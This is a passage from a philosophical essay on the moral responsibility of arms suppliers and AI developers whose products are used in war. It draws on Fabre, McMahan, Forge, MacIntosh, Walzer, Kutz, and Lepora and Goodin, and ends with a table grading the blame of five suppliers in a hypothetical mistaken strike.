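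Fichtelberg also says that an engineer who designs "a perfectly normal weapon of war" is not responsible if soldiers turn it on civilians. This is too lenient as a general rule. A rifle is a normal weapon, but selling rifles to a militia known for massacres is much like his own example of arming a street gang. The exemption works for designing the rifle, but the decision about whom to sell it to needs a separate justification.

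Opponents of supplier responsibility also cite arms makers. Leamer, for example, pointed out in The Washington Times that earlier suppliers had no veto over how their products were used. But a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer shouting about murder has no veto over its use either, and is still to blame for the sale.

The comparison with AI developers fails because a missile's function is largely settled when it leaves the factory, whereas a general AI model may become part of a weapon system only later, when another company connects it to intelligence reports and target lists. At the time of sale, an AI developer may therefore know much less than a missile maker about what its product will do. But a developer that keeps running or adapting the model may have more chances to find out and more ways to respond.

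### The private soldier

Suppliers sometimes defend military work by appealing to the freedom to choose one's occupation. Fabre's *In Defence of Mercenarism* (2010) examines this defence through three imagined people who fight for pay. Blue enlists in a national army and White joins a private military company, and each goes wherever their superiors send them. Red works freelance and has considerable control over where to go and for what purpose. Fabre thinks that if freedom of occupation gives Blue a right to take the job, it gives White and Red the same right.

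But she finds that this freedom cannot justify the contract as a whole, because both parties need the right to make it, and a state that hires soldiers is not trying to earn a living. The justification has to come from the soldiers' purpose of defending people against unjust threats. Their right to sell their services, and the state's right to buy them, therefore depend on whether the war is just. Without that condition, Fabre points out, a Mafia henchman could claim a right to kill shopkeepers who refuse to pay protection money.

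Fabre argues partly from the assumption that arms makers may sell guns to people who need them for legitimate defence. She concludes that private soldiers may offer their services for the same purpose. She also rejects the complaint that it is wrong to profit from war, because firms that feed and clothe armies profit from it too. She judges a sale by what it helps to bring about, so a firm that knowingly sells surgical instruments to doctors who experiment on people without their consent has no right to make that sale, even though the instruments are ordinary.

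Fabre's argument supports both parts of the "picking your battles" position. Suppliers may help in a just war and be paid for it. In an unjust war, their freedom to choose their work gives them no excuse, because it makes them responsible for that choice. Fabre thinks that an army has a duty to fight when its civilian leaders order it to, but that a private company has no duty to accept the government's contract.

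An AI developer can resemble either White or Red, depending on its contract terms. If it lets the military use its model for any lawful purpose, as Michigan Public says xAI did, it is in roughly White's position, and the customer decides how the model is used. If its contract forbids certain uses, it is closer to Red. Fabre thinks freelance work can be morally less risky than joining an army, because Red has more control and so is better placed to avoid unjust missions.

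Blue, White and Red stop resembling an AI developer at the moment of killing. They are on the spot, may see whom they are about to shoot and can refuse to fire. The developer is usually absent, and its model may serve thousands of operations at once. The developer may be unable to refuse one strike while allowing the next, so the choices it can make in advance matter more.

### Soldiers who obey orders

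The numbered argument, that suppliers are freer than soldiers under orders, appeals to the traditional view that soldiers are not responsible for the justice of a war their leaders have ordered them to fight. McMahan rejects that view in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*. He begins with a scene in Shakespeare's *Henry V* in which a soldier says on the eve of battle that if the king's cause is wrong, obedience clears his men of the crime. McMahan notes that the soldier is claiming he would have done nothing wrong, which is more than an excuse.

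McMahan considers several reasons for agreeing with the soldier. One is that soldiers are coerced, but threats cannot make a wrongful killing right. If a gunman will shoot Ann unless she kills Ben, she still has no right to kill him. The threat may excuse her to some degree, depending on how severe it is, but few soldiers face execution for refusing to fight.

A better reason is that armies need obedience to protect people. McMahan compares soldiers with jailers, who should not release a prisoner merely because they privately believe the court convicted the wrong person. But courts use impartial procedures that are more reliable than a jailer's opinion, and he thinks no comparable procedure governs decisions to go to war. He also doubts that conscientious refusal does armies much harm. When groups of Israeli soldiers refused to serve in Lebanon in 1982, and others refused to serve in the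 occupied territories twenty years later, he saw no loss in the army's ability to fight defensive wars. Two small groups are limited evidence, though, and widespread refusal might do more harm.

If McMahan is right, soldiers who fight in an unjust war do wrong even under orders. The "picking your battles" argument then loses its contrast between soldiers and suppliers, but its conclusion survives, because a firm that freely chooses to supply the same war can hardly be excused because it was following the government's wishes. If the traditional view is right, soldiers are cleared because they have little freedom, but suppliers with plenty of freedom cannot use that defence. The argument depends only on suppliers being free enough to answer for their choices. Soldiers' freedom affects how their blame compares with that of suppliers.

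The traditional view raises a difficulty for the argument, because if soldiers in an unjust war do no wrong by fighting, a firm that arms them may not seem complicit in any wrong. But traditional theorists hold the leaders who started the war responsible for it, and the firm contributes to what those leaders are doing. On both views, soldiers also do wrong when they deliberately attack civilians, so a firm that knowingly helps them do that is complicit.

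Another reason some traditional theorists clear soldiers is that they fight on behalf of a political community, not as private individuals. A supplier to an elected government might claim the same status. The claim fits a firm working under a wartime order better than one that negotiates its price and looks for customers in several countries. Fichtelberg points out that American arms makers sell throughout the world, and thinks the industry puts profit ahead of patriotism.

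### The need for work

A graduate with debts and one job offer does not choose as freely as a large company does. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. On average, respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six job factors. Among those in their final year or just graduated, 48% had no concern about the military using their work, and 30% said it was a concern or a strong concern.

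Canadian respondents more often wrote that they were desperate for any job in the field, while Americans more often said that pay and career progress mattered more to them. Someone who would otherwise be unable to pay the rent has an excuse, though only a partial one if the work does grave harm, but someone who turns down a decent job elsewhere for a better salary has made the kind of choice the argument is about. The survey recorded people's reasons but not how many alternatives they had, and its sample is too small and self-selected to show how common each situation is.

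Respondents who were concerned about military use often said their comfort depended on what their own team would be doing. One said they would have felt differently if the companies had "directly developed arms". These students already distinguish between projects, which suggests that an engineer who needs the job may still be able to refuse a particular assignment. Some well-known scientists have gone further. The mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to share his work with missile makers, and the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a government panel on missile defence. But both had established careers, so their example is weak evidence of what a new graduate could do.

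Economic pressure excuses firms less often than it excuses people. A company that would earn less without a military contract faces a less serious loss than a person who cannot pay the rent. The case is harder for a small manufacturer that depends on one military customer and would have to lay off its staff if it refused an order. Saving those jobs is a serious reason to accept, although it could not justify knowingly supplying a massacre.

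### Contracts signed before the war

Armed forces buy equipment years before they know where they will use it. A firm that signed in peacetime can fairly say it never chose the war in which its equipment is used. WBUR reported that the US military used Claude in its Middle East operation a day after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic's Pentagon contract dated from the previous summer, and officials had already said they would keep using its tools whatever the company wanted.

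McMahan, in *Can Soldiers Be Expected to Know Whether Their War Is Just?*, discusses a soldier in a similar position, who volunteered in peacetime and then gets orders to fight an unexpected war in a remote country. Experts dispute the government's reasons for the war, and there is little time to reflect. McMahan thinks that having enlisted does not settle whether the soldier should fight. If the doubts are serious and the soldier's own country is not in danger, the morally safer course is usually to refuse.

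Before a war starts, a supplier already knows that armed forces fight wars, even if it cannot predict which one its customer will fight, and it can check whether the contract lets it object or withdraw. If it signs a ten-year contract that allows every lawful use and gives it no right to withdraw, it has chosen to give up its later options. It is responsible for taking that risk, though less so than if it had signed after the war began, knowing the facts.

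When the firm extends the contract, adds features or fixes faults during the war, it is making a new decision, and it knows more than it did at the start. Its promise to the customer is a reason to continue but does not oblige it to help with serious wrongdoing. Sometimes it can withdraw from some uses while continuing to support others. If the firm no longer has any control over the product, for example because the customer already holds a working copy, its responsibility depends mainly on the terms it originally accepted.

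### What an engineer can know

A single engineer may work on a tiny part of a large system and never learn what the system is for. Fichtelberg accepts that some subcontractors do not know the ultimate purpose of their work. He leaves open how far engineers have a duty to find out.

McMahan offers a principle for soldiers that helps here. A false belief can excuse someone who had good grounds for it, but the more that is at stake in acting on it, the better those grounds must be. A soldier who wrongly but reasonably believes that a minor war is just, and who is sent where there is little fighting, may have a strong excuse. The same evidence gives him a much weaker excuse if he will kill many people and help bring about a catastrophe.

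Under this principle, the fastener manufacturer in the warehouse case has little obligation, because its ordinary bolts make only a small difference to any one strike. The contractor's engineer has a much greater obligation. If officers say that the new drone images are reliable, and a mistake could mean bombing a shelter, the engineer should ask how the images were tested.

McMahan also argues that soldiers should distrust their own confidence that their side is right. He thinks at most one side in a war can be just, and in some wars neither is, so more sides have fought unjustly than justly. People also tend to believe their own side is right. A supplier has the same bias and also has a financial interest. The customer's record matters too. McMahan thinks a Norwegian soldier takes less moral risk than an American one in obeying an order to fight, and a supplier could compare customers in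 the same way.

McMahan's presumption against fighting applies only partly to suppliers. It relies partly on the idea that killing innocent people intentionally is worse than failing to save them, and a supplier usually doesn't intend to kill anyone. Much military supply also happens in peacetime, when it may help to prevent a war. The presumption is weaker still when a country is clearly defending itself, as he accepts for soldiers. But when a government has begun a disputed war far from home and orders more targeting software, a supplier that can't tell whether the war is just has good reason to hold back until it knows more.

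## Two rival positions: never design weapons, and a duty to supply them

A supplier that chooses which military work to accept has to judge each customer and project, often on little evidence. The philosopher John Forge, who rejects all weapons design, argues that nobody can judge well enough to justify designing weapons. Another philosopher, Duncan MacIntosh, thinks the arms industry does the most good when it does not discriminate between customers. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, argues that engineers have a duty to help defend their country.

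### Kalashnikov's question

Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 assault rifle just after the Second World War. It is cheap to make and easy to maintain, and according to NDTV (2014) it has killed more people than any other firearm. Forge's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) discusses its use in three wars. The North Vietnamese army carried it in what Forge accepts as a just defence of its homeland. Soviet soldiers carried it into Afghanistan, where they had much less right to be, and Al Qaeda used it in Iraq. The rifles from Vietnam have probably rusted by now, but the design survives, and anyone with the skills and materials can make more.

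Kalashnikov told The Times in 2006 that he did not worry when people used his guns for national liberation or defence, but that the killing of peaceful people distressed him. He calmed himself by remembering that he had invented the gun to protect his country. Near the end of his life he wrote to Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, and the newspaper Izvestia published the letter after his death. According to WGBH (2014), he described his spiritual pain as "unbearable" and asked whether he was to blame for the deaths his rifle had caused.

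Kirill replied that responsibility for a weapon lies with "the ill-intentioned people who use it", not its inventor, according to Interfax's *Patriarch tells Kalashnikov he is not responsible for deaths of people killed* (2014). This argument from the user's free choice answers only part of Kalashnikov's question. He had asked whether he was responsible for the dead "even if they were enemies", which includes people whom soldiers killed in legitimate defence. To console him about those deaths, Kirill would have had to say the killing was justified. He may have meant something like that when he called Kalashnikov an "example of patriotism" in the reply, as quoted in International Business Times' *AK-47 Inventor Mikhail Kalashnikov Haunted by Ghosts of Rifle's Victims*.

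### Forge's case against designing weapons

Forge starts from the rule that it is wrong to harm people without justification. He extends it with what he calls the means principle, under which it is also wrong to knowingly equip others to do harm, unless that harm is justified. The principle covers weapons designers even though nobody gets hurt in the laboratory. They know they are equipping others to do harm, because weapons are made to kill people and destroy things.

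He counts the command and control software that armed forces need to use their weapons as a product of weapons research. On his account, the contractor that built the targeting software in the warehouse case did weapons research, and an AI developer that adapts a model for that software probably does too. The caterer and the maker of ordinary bolts do not.

The means principle allows justified harm, so it does not by itself forbid designing a rifle for a country under attack. Forge objects that the design outlasts the reason for it. He imagines a researcher, J, who designs a weapon because a wicked invader threatens her country. After the emergency passes, someone uses her design in an unjust war. Enthusiasts still build the onager, a one-armed catapult that the defenders of Syracuse used in 212 BCE. Forge's *The Morality of Weapons Design and Development* (2018) gives a grimmer example.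 Germany's standard infantry rifle in both world wars went into production in 1898, after 25 years of work. Between 1941 and 1945 the Germans used it to murder millions of civilians in the Soviet Union, which the designers who began work in the 1870s could not have foreseen.

A designer can also lose control of a weapon within a single war. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. By the time the Americans had their bombs, it was clear that Germany had none. In June 1945 Szilard and other scientists urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island. The government ignored them and bombed two Japanese cities. The implosion design from the American bomb project is part of today's thermonuclear weapons.

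Forge argues that there is no kind of weapon that designers can always build with a clear conscience. Even missile defence could help a country carry out a nuclear first strike, by stopping the few missiles its victim had left. A precision bomb that lets an air force hit a bridge and spare the hospital beside it can also be used to hit the hospital. Weapons built to deter can also be used in war, as when the United States rearmed the cruise missiles it had once aimed at the Warsaw Pact and used them in the Gulf wars.

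These examples show that a designer cannot guarantee good use, but not that designing is wrong. Refusing also has unknown consequences, since the invader might win without J's weapon. Forge therefore needs a further premise, that someone who provides the means to harm must be confident that doing so is justified, while someone who stands aside need not be. That premise is reasonable up to a point, because we ask more of a person who hands out guns than of one who stays out of the fight. It becomes less convincing as the present danger grows, because an army at the border is much more certain than an unjust war that might happen in fifty years.

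### What Forge allows for self-defence

Forge's position has become stricter. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004) he allowed weapons research if there was a strong assurance that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause. In the 2007 essay he advised young scientists never to do it in peacetime, and to do it only under an immediate threat of aggression. In that case, he wrote, they should form a collective, keep the patents and license the designs to state producers until the threat had passed. Any remaining weapons would then have to be destroyed. Forge admitted that this might be utopian.

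By the time he published *Designed to Kill* (2013), Forge had concluded that every attempted justification for designing weapons fails. In his 2018 book, he addresses the most plausible one, that a country needs the weapon to fight a just war. He argues that the harm from a new weapon includes whatever harm people later do with it, so the designer cannot show that the war meets the condition of proportionate harm. In a review of Forge's 2019 book, Alex Leveringhaus summarizes Forge's view as holding that weapons research is neither permissible nor excusable.

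That is harsher than the essay on Kalashnikov, where Forge thought we need not judge well-meaning designers severely, because only the atomic bomb made everyone see how far a design could spread. This excuse fits Szilard better than Kalashnikov, who designed his rifle after Hiroshima, in a country where the Germans had just murdered civilians with a weapon designed half a century earlier.

The hardest case for Forge is a country that has been invaded. Even his 2007 exception may come too late to help, because weapons take years to develop. He lists radar among the inventions that people made under dire threat, but British work on it began in 1935, four years before the war. A country that strictly obeyed his rule would start its research only when it was invaded, by an aggressor that had not followed the rule. Under his later view, J should refuse weapons work even then.

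He can partly reply that his argument is mainly about new designs. An invaded country may chiefly need large numbers of existing weapons, and a factory that makes more shells of an old type adds no new design, though some of the shells may outlast the war. Forge also has a hard case for anyone who would make an exception for victims. He imagines J, a nuclear scientist in a state that a powerful nuclear country has branded a rogue. J's work on a deterrent might prevent an invasion, but it might also save a regime that then attacks its neighbours with the same weapons. The case gives scientists a strong reason to consider which government they would be saving, but a much weaker reason to refuse to work for any government.

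### The sniper and the psychopath

MacIntosh defends the arms industry with a parable in *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a chapter of Schoeni and Vestner's *Ethical Dilemmas in the Global Defense Industry* (2023). He uses "psychopath" as a neutral term for someone who cares only about himself and feels no guilt.

A sniper has pinned down a platoon and wounded one of its members, who is crying for help. Every few minutes another soldier runs out to rescue him, and the sniper kills the rescuer. The platoon has a safe way out, but nobody will abandon the wounded man. Their reasons include friendship, a promise, military duty and religious belief.

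One member is a psychopath, and none of these reasons moves him. He needs the others to get home, but they won't leave while the wounded man is alive, and every rescue attempt leaves fewer of them. So he shoots the man. "Problem solved," he says, "let's move out." The others are outraged and secretly grateful, and they all retreat.

MacIntosh asks whether the platoon could have reached this result decently, perhaps by drawing straws or firing together. He doubts it. Each soldier's reasons to attempt a rescue are also reasons to vote against the killing, and each would rightly feel some guilt afterwards. Even a pure altruist who fired to save the greatest number would have to override friendship, promises and the man's rights, much as the psychopath does. So it may be better for one person without scruples to do what the situation requires while everyone else keeps theirs, an arrangement MacIntosh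 calls a moral division of labour.

He then considers who could properly have put a psychopath in the platoon. A commander who did so deliberately would share the guilt, because anyone who would be guilty of doing something is also guilty if they arrange it. It would be better if the commander had tried to weed out psychopaths and luckily failed, and best if the psychopath had decided to be there himself.

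The parable applies to arms makers. Most societies need weapons at some time, but wanting to profit from devices for killing people is, on the face of it, a suspect motive. People with that motive enter the business voluntarily, so nobody else is morally tainted by having put them there. MacIntosh thinks most of them are ordinary people, not psychopaths, whose one unusual trait is that they are able to build such things.

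The inference from the platoon to the arms industry is weak, because governments order weapons, pay for them with taxes and often fund the research. A defence ministry that signs a contract resembles the commander who deliberately includes a psychopath. By MacIntosh's own principle, then, the ministry does not have clean hands, and the voters who elected the government may not either.

The parable also doesn't show that the supplier is blameless. MacIntosh leaves open the possibility that the psychopath acted wrongly and that the good result redeemed the wrong. In that case, the platoon could be grateful to a man who still deserved blame. The psychopath could also see that the shot would free everyone else, whereas an arms dealer rarely knows who will benefit from a sale.

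### Selling to every side

So far the parable could support a firm that arms only defenders, but MacIntosh goes further. He thinks the industry must be ready to sell to anybody, good or bad, and that if it is unclear which side is right in a civil war, a firm should sell to the highest bidder, or even to all bidders.

He bases this on a theory of history. Advanced weapons require a large population, a lot of money and stable institutions, and he thinks societies acquire these by offering people dignity, security and rights. He concludes that in the long run the best-armed societies tend to be the most just, and that war is how rival cultures discover which is better. The United States has far more weapons than it will ever use, and he thinks this reassures other countries that someone will punish aggressors, so they can safely behave well themselves. He expects critics to cite Germany, Russia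 and China as counterexamples, and replies that Germany lost, Russia lost and is still losing, and China progressed only by becoming more like the West.

His answer about Germany is the least satisfactory. Germany lost after it had overrun much of Europe and murdered millions of people. A firm that had armed it in 1939, trusting that justice wins on average, would have been badly wrong about that customer. Even if that generalisation holds over centuries, it gives a seller little guidance about a particular buyer.

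The theory also depends on good weapons being expensive. That is plausible for aircraft carriers, but MacIntosh applies it to small arms too, and almost anyone can afford a rifle. Edmund Byrne's *Can Arms Be Sold Responsibly in the Global Market?* (2007) cites a study of 49 major conflicts in the 1990s, in 46 of which the fighters used only small arms. Between 80 and 90% of the people killed were civilians. Byrne puts small arms at only about $10 billion of the $850 billion the world then spent on its militaries each year. The AK-47 is the hardest case for MacIntosh because it reached every side and was cheap enough for almost anyone to buy.

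Elsewhere in the same chapter, MacIntosh suggests that firms could build weapons that rust out after five years, or that the maker can switch off at the request of its government or the United Nations. This would limit the use of captured or resold weapons, though not of copies. It also fits badly with selling to all bidders, since an off switch is meant to stop some users and not others.

### A debt to the country and its soldiers

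Founders of defence-technology firms usually argue for arming their own side, not everyone. In April 2026 Palantir, which built the US military's AI-assisted targeting platform, posted a 22-point manifesto on X titled *The Technological Republic, in brief*. Fortune (2026) reports that it had drawn 32 million views. Its points come from a book by Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, the company's head of corporate affairs. The first is that Silicon Valley owes the United States a "moral debt" for enabling its success, and that its engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in national defence. Palmer Luckey had complained about choosy defence companies, but Karp also blames the engineers who spent decades on apps and social media and never offered to help.

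Many people would accept that they owe something to a country that educated and protected them. But they might repay that debt by protecting hospitals from hackers rather than by building targeting software. The debt also has limits. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates points out that nobody should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. An engineer can likewise accept Karp's premise and still refuse to help with a particular war. Palantir also earns money from the work it describes as an obligation, which is a reason to ask for more argument than there is in the manifesto's first point.

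A better basis for a duty to supply weapons is what a country owes its soldiers. In *The Ethics of Better Weapons* (2023), Ayres, Govern and Meier conclude from a military lawyer's perspective that developing the best weapons possible is permissible and even obligatory, subject to legal review of each weapon. They point out that the law of armed conflict lets soldiers use deadly force against an identified enemy as a first option, and use superior weapons to reduce the risk to themselves.

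Soldiers under orders cannot choose their missions, so a government that sends them to fight owes them decent equipment. That obligation belongs to the government, and it is harder to see why any particular firm should share it, especially if others are willing to do the work. Soldiers on the other side can make the same claim on their own government. If every country acts on it, all the armies will be better armed, but their soldiers may be no safer.

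### Shorter and more discriminating wars

Supporters of supplying weapons also argue that better weapons shorten wars by letting one side win quickly, or make them more discriminating because fewer bombs go astray. Adam Henschke's *Weapons for pacifism* takes a related middle position, arguing that because war does so much harm and designers' choices affect how much, there may be a moral duty to design "pacifist" weapons. MacIntosh thinks that as more societies become good, the best weapons will be precise ones with tightly controlled lethality.

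Forge's example of the bridge and the hospital is a good reply to the claim that precision is always humane, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that precision saves lives when commanders want to spare civilians. The narrower claim gives real support to a supplier that knows enough about its customer. Even then, precision solves only part of the problem. In the warehouse case, the missile hit the intended building, but the officer was wrong about who was inside.

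The claim about shorter wars depends on one side keeping its advantage. Once both sides have a weapon, it may prolong wars instead. Byrne writes that easy access to small arms makes conflicts longer and more severe.

### What each view assumes about a weapon's future

Forge is right only if designers cannot predict where any weapon will end up well enough to weigh its later harms against a present danger. MacIntosh's argument requires that weapons end up mostly with the more just side, and soon enough to matter to the people they now endanger. Karp's argument requires that the country remain worth defending and that its weapons stay out of other hands.

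The example of the AK-47 supports Forge against both of them, but it is an extreme case. Many workshops can copy a rifle, whereas a modern fighter aircraft soon stops flying without spare parts and skilled maintenance. Designers can therefore know a good deal about how far some weapons are likely to spread. This is a reason to be most wary of new designs that are cheap, durable and easy to copy, even when the first customer is a country that has been invaded, and to help that customer with existing weapons or with equipment that needs continuing support. A supplier can withdraw software that runs only on its own servers, but anyone who has a working copy of a program can keep using it and pass it on.

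## How close, how specific and how essential the contribution is

Forge, MacIntosh and Karp argue mainly about people who make weapons. But an air base also needs caterers, and most people would judge them more gently than the makers of its missiles. Philosophers have tried to explain this difference mostly while addressing the separate question of which workers an enemy may attack in war.

### What soldiers need to fight and what they need to live

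Michael Walzer gave the best-known answer in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls extraordinarily influential. He distinguished workers who make what soldiers need to fight from those who make what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live. In his view, an enemy may attack people in a tank factory if military necessity requires it, but not people in a food-processing plant, even one that produces only army rations, because soldiers would have to eat in peacetime too. Walzer grouped clothing and medical supplies with food. In a later article, quoted in First Things' *Fruit Trees*, he added power and water.

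Walzer thought that an enemy may attack the tank workers only in the factory, not at home, and only if it has no other way to stop the work without significant risk. He conceded that he might have drawn the line too finely.

The caterer is on the protected side of this line and the missile maker is not. A cloud host that rents computing power to hospitals, shops and an air force looks much like a power company. The bolts are harder to place because a missile cannot fly without them, but civil aircraft builders buy them too.

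In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, Fabre (2009) questions the distinction between supplying weapons and supplying things like food. She points out that an army could not fight without food, shelter, protective clothing and medical care, just as it could not fight without weapons and transport. If tank workers lose their immunity from attack because the army cannot fight without what they make, it is unclear why cooks should keep theirs. She thought the question had become more pressing because armies in Iraq and Afghanistan relied on private contractors for such help.

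Suppose that a surrounded garrison is shelling a town, and a contractor flies in food, knowing that the shelling would otherwise stop within a week. The contractor does more to keep the shelling going than the firm that sold the garrison one of its hundred guns. Walzer can reply that food is not warlike, but the people in the town have no reason to care about that distinction.

One alternative is to measure how much a person contributes, whatever the product. Fabre and Jeff McMahan both favour some version of this, according to a 2020 post by the philosopher Carolina Sartorio on the blog Justice Everywhere. This measure could protect the ordinary cook but not the contractor who keeps the garrison fed. Koontz, another critic of Walzer, would instead strengthen civilians' protection by withdrawing it only from those who pose a direct threat.

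### Being liable to attack and being to blame

Walzer, Fabre and Koontz disagree about whom an enemy may attack. Being liable to attack takes more than sharing the blame for a wrong, so a caterer whom nobody may attack can still be partly to blame.

Walzer's answer also depends on facts that have no bearing on blame. On his view, soldiers who defend their country against an invader lose their immunity from attack simply by fighting, although they have done nothing wrong, and the workers who build their tanks can lose it too.

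Walzer's discussion of merchant seamen is a clearer example. Under the old naval rules, a warship could stop and seize a merchant ship carrying military supplies, but could use force against the crew only if they resisted. Submarines could not easily do this because they were vulnerable on the surface and had no men to spare for a captured ship and no room for prisoners, so their commanders began sinking merchant ships without warning. Walzer accepts that the seamen lost their protection once nobody could seize their ships peacefully. But because the seamen were doing the same work as before, the submarine cannot have made them more blameworthy, even if it may have made them liable to attack.

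Two of the features that Walzer and Fabre examine matter for blame: whether a product serves fighting in particular, and how much the fighting depends on it. A sharp boundary matters much less for blame, though soldiers need one because they have to know quickly whom they may shoot. Kellogg considered giving contractors partial immunity in proportion to their involvement in combat, but rejected the idea because it would weaken the rule that protects civilians from the worst of war. Blame can come in degrees because nobody has to act on it in the middle of a battle.

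### Joining a shared project

A contribution can be so small that it seems to make no difference. The legal philosopher Kutz (2000) argues in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* that many of the worst harms involve contributions like this, because people cause them together. If individuals were responsible only for the effects they produced themselves, nobody would be responsible for what the group did.

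Christopher Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people. About 1,000 aircraft with some 8,000 crewmen took part, according to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk he gave. The same number of people would have died with 999 aircraft, so each crewman could truthfully say that staying at home would have changed nothing. Kutz still holds them accountable because he thinks a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong answers for what the group does, regardless of how much difference their own part makes.

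He does not conclude that everyone involved deserves the same treatment. In *Complicitous Accountability*, another chapter of the same book, he argues that the proper response depends on the relationships among the participant, the victims and onlookers. He also discusses people who fail, or refuse, to see what their work contributes to.

The contractor's engineer in the warehouse case, who sits with the officers and keeps their targeting software running, fits this account well. Kutz extends participation to people linked by contract or employment, so being a paid outsider does not exempt the engineer. But Kutz separates participation from what he calls facilitation, which is helping others do wrong without intentionally promoting it. A fastener manufacturer that only sells a box of bolts looks more like a facilitator than a participant.

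Kutz's principle is difficult to apply because its result depends on how the shared project is described. If the project is winning the war, the caterer takes part in it along with everyone else on the base, but if it is destroying the warehouse, perhaps only the officers do. Suppliers will naturally prefer the narrow description.

Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, focuses on a person's professional role, whereas Kutz focuses on intentions. She argues that people can be complicit because their role depends on the principles that make up the institution they work in. This helps with the case of the engineer, whose job is to serve the way this unit chooses its targets, so if the unit's standards are bad, the engineer's work is bad too. The fastener manufacturer's work would be the same if the air force had different standards or did not exist.

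### A graded account

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin argue that Kutz blurs the difference between participating in a project from the inside and contributing to it from the outside. Someone can give money to a Scout troop without joining it, and the United States could lend Britain ships for its war against Germany without fighting alongside it. Lepora and Goodin think contributing is enough for complicity if the contributor knows, or is culpable for not knowing, that the act helps the project and that the project is wrong. The fastener manufacturer therefore cannot clear itself by pointing out that it never joined the project.

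Passing this threshold means only that a supplier has "a case to answer". How much blame it deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely the supplier acted, what it knew or should have known, how essential and how close its contribution was, whether the contribution could be reversed, and how much it shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

A contributor's blame depends partly on how bad the wrong is, but not on how much blame the person who commits it deserves. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because he acted freely while Jim was coerced. Similarly, an officer who orders a strike in a panic may have a partial excuse, but that excuse does not extend to a supplier who knew that panicked strikes were common at that base.

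Pressure can remove a supplier's blame, as when an emergency law forces a cloud host to keep its machines running. A supplier that acts in ignorance is still responsible for what it could and should have found out, but not for what it had no way of knowing.

Lepora and Goodin grade how essential a contribution is by imagining the different ways in which the wrong might come about. Their measure, which they call centrality, is a ratio:

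centrality = probability of the routes to the wrong that need the contribution ÷ probability of all the routes to it

Suppose that over the coming month there is a 6% chance that the air force will strike the warehouse because of the AI model's ranking, a 3% chance that it will do so because of an analyst's own mistake, and a 1% chance that it will act on a false tip. If these routes do not overlap, the total chance of a strike is 10%, and the model's centrality is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. Every route needs a missile, so if only one firm could provide missiles, that firm's centrality would be 1. Whether other firms would have filled the order is a large, separate question. The caterer's centrality is close to zero because hardly any route needs its food.

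If Sartorio's blog post "Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees" is right, it makes no sense to say that one firm caused more of a death than another. The ratio also answers part of this objection, because centrality compares how many of the likely routes depend on each firm, and that number can differ even if causation is all or nothing.

Lepora and Goodin calculate this before the event, because morality is supposed to guide people who do not yet know what will happen. They count a back-up assassin as a contributor even if the first assassin's shot is fatal. By the same reasoning, a second cloud host that the air force pays to take over in an emergency contributes even if the emergency never comes.

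Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, uses the case of a villain who collects donations to hire a hitman. Hundreds of criminals donate far more money than the villain needs, so any one donor's cash may go unused. Bazargan-Forward finds it unclear why slightly raising the chance of the murder should make such a donor liable for it, and thinks the liability is better explained by the donors having authorised the villain to act for them.

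If Bazargan-Forward is right, ordinary suppliers have a stronger defence than the donors, because the air force does not drop bombs on their behalf. The fastener manufacturer, for example, works for the air force's suppliers. An unneeded supplier might then bear no share of blame for the deaths, though it could still be to blame for being ready to help.

Lepora and Goodin define a contribution's closeness by its place in the chain of events leading to the wrong. They think an early contribution counts for less because more choices and accidents may still prevent the wrong. If that is the reason, closeness should matter little when the outcome is nearly certain. Bazargan-Forward compares asking a friend to commit a murder, with a 60% chance that the friend will do it, to building a killing machine that works 60% of the time. The basis of responsibility is the same in both cases, even though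 one depends on another person's free choice. A firm that sells shells to an army bombarding a city is several steps from the deaths, but it can be almost sure they will happen.

An irreversible contribution counts for more because it can lock in what follows. The maker of a missile, for example, cannot take it back after delivery. A host can shut down a server, but each day it keeps the server running, it contributes again and has had more time to find out what it is helping.

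Lepora and Goodin also ask whether the contributor helped to make the plan or only followed it. One scientist might help to plan a nuclear bomb, while another is paid to do a technical job to someone else's specification. Lepora and Goodin consider both complicit, although the two played very different parts. Shared purpose is also a matter of degree, and people often have several purposes at once.

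### The five suppliers compared

None of the five suppliers in the warehouse case could have predicted that one officer would leave one report unopened. If that was a single lapse, none of them would bear much blame under the graded account, unless a supplier's own fault contributed to the mistake. If instead officers at this base regularly approve targets without reading the latest surveillance, and the engineer has watched them do it, the suppliers compare as follows.

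| Supplier | Knowledge | How essential | How near | Can it stop? | Share of blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's engineer | Has seen the careless approvals | High when officers rely on the new drone images | Very near | Yes, at once | Largest |
| AI developer | Knows or should know how its model errs | High when officers follow the ranking | Fairly near | Yes, if it still controls the model | Moderate; large if it hid a failed test |
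| Cloud host | None until someone reports the practice | Low | Middling | Yes, with some delay | Little or none; grows after a credible report |
| Fastener manufacturer | Knows the bolts are for missiles | Low for one firm's bolts | Far | Not after delivery | Small |
| Caterer | At most, gossip | Almost nil | Near in time only | Yes | Almost none |

The wrong is equally bad in every row. None of the suppliers wanted to kill families, so shared purpose adds nothing to anyone's blame.

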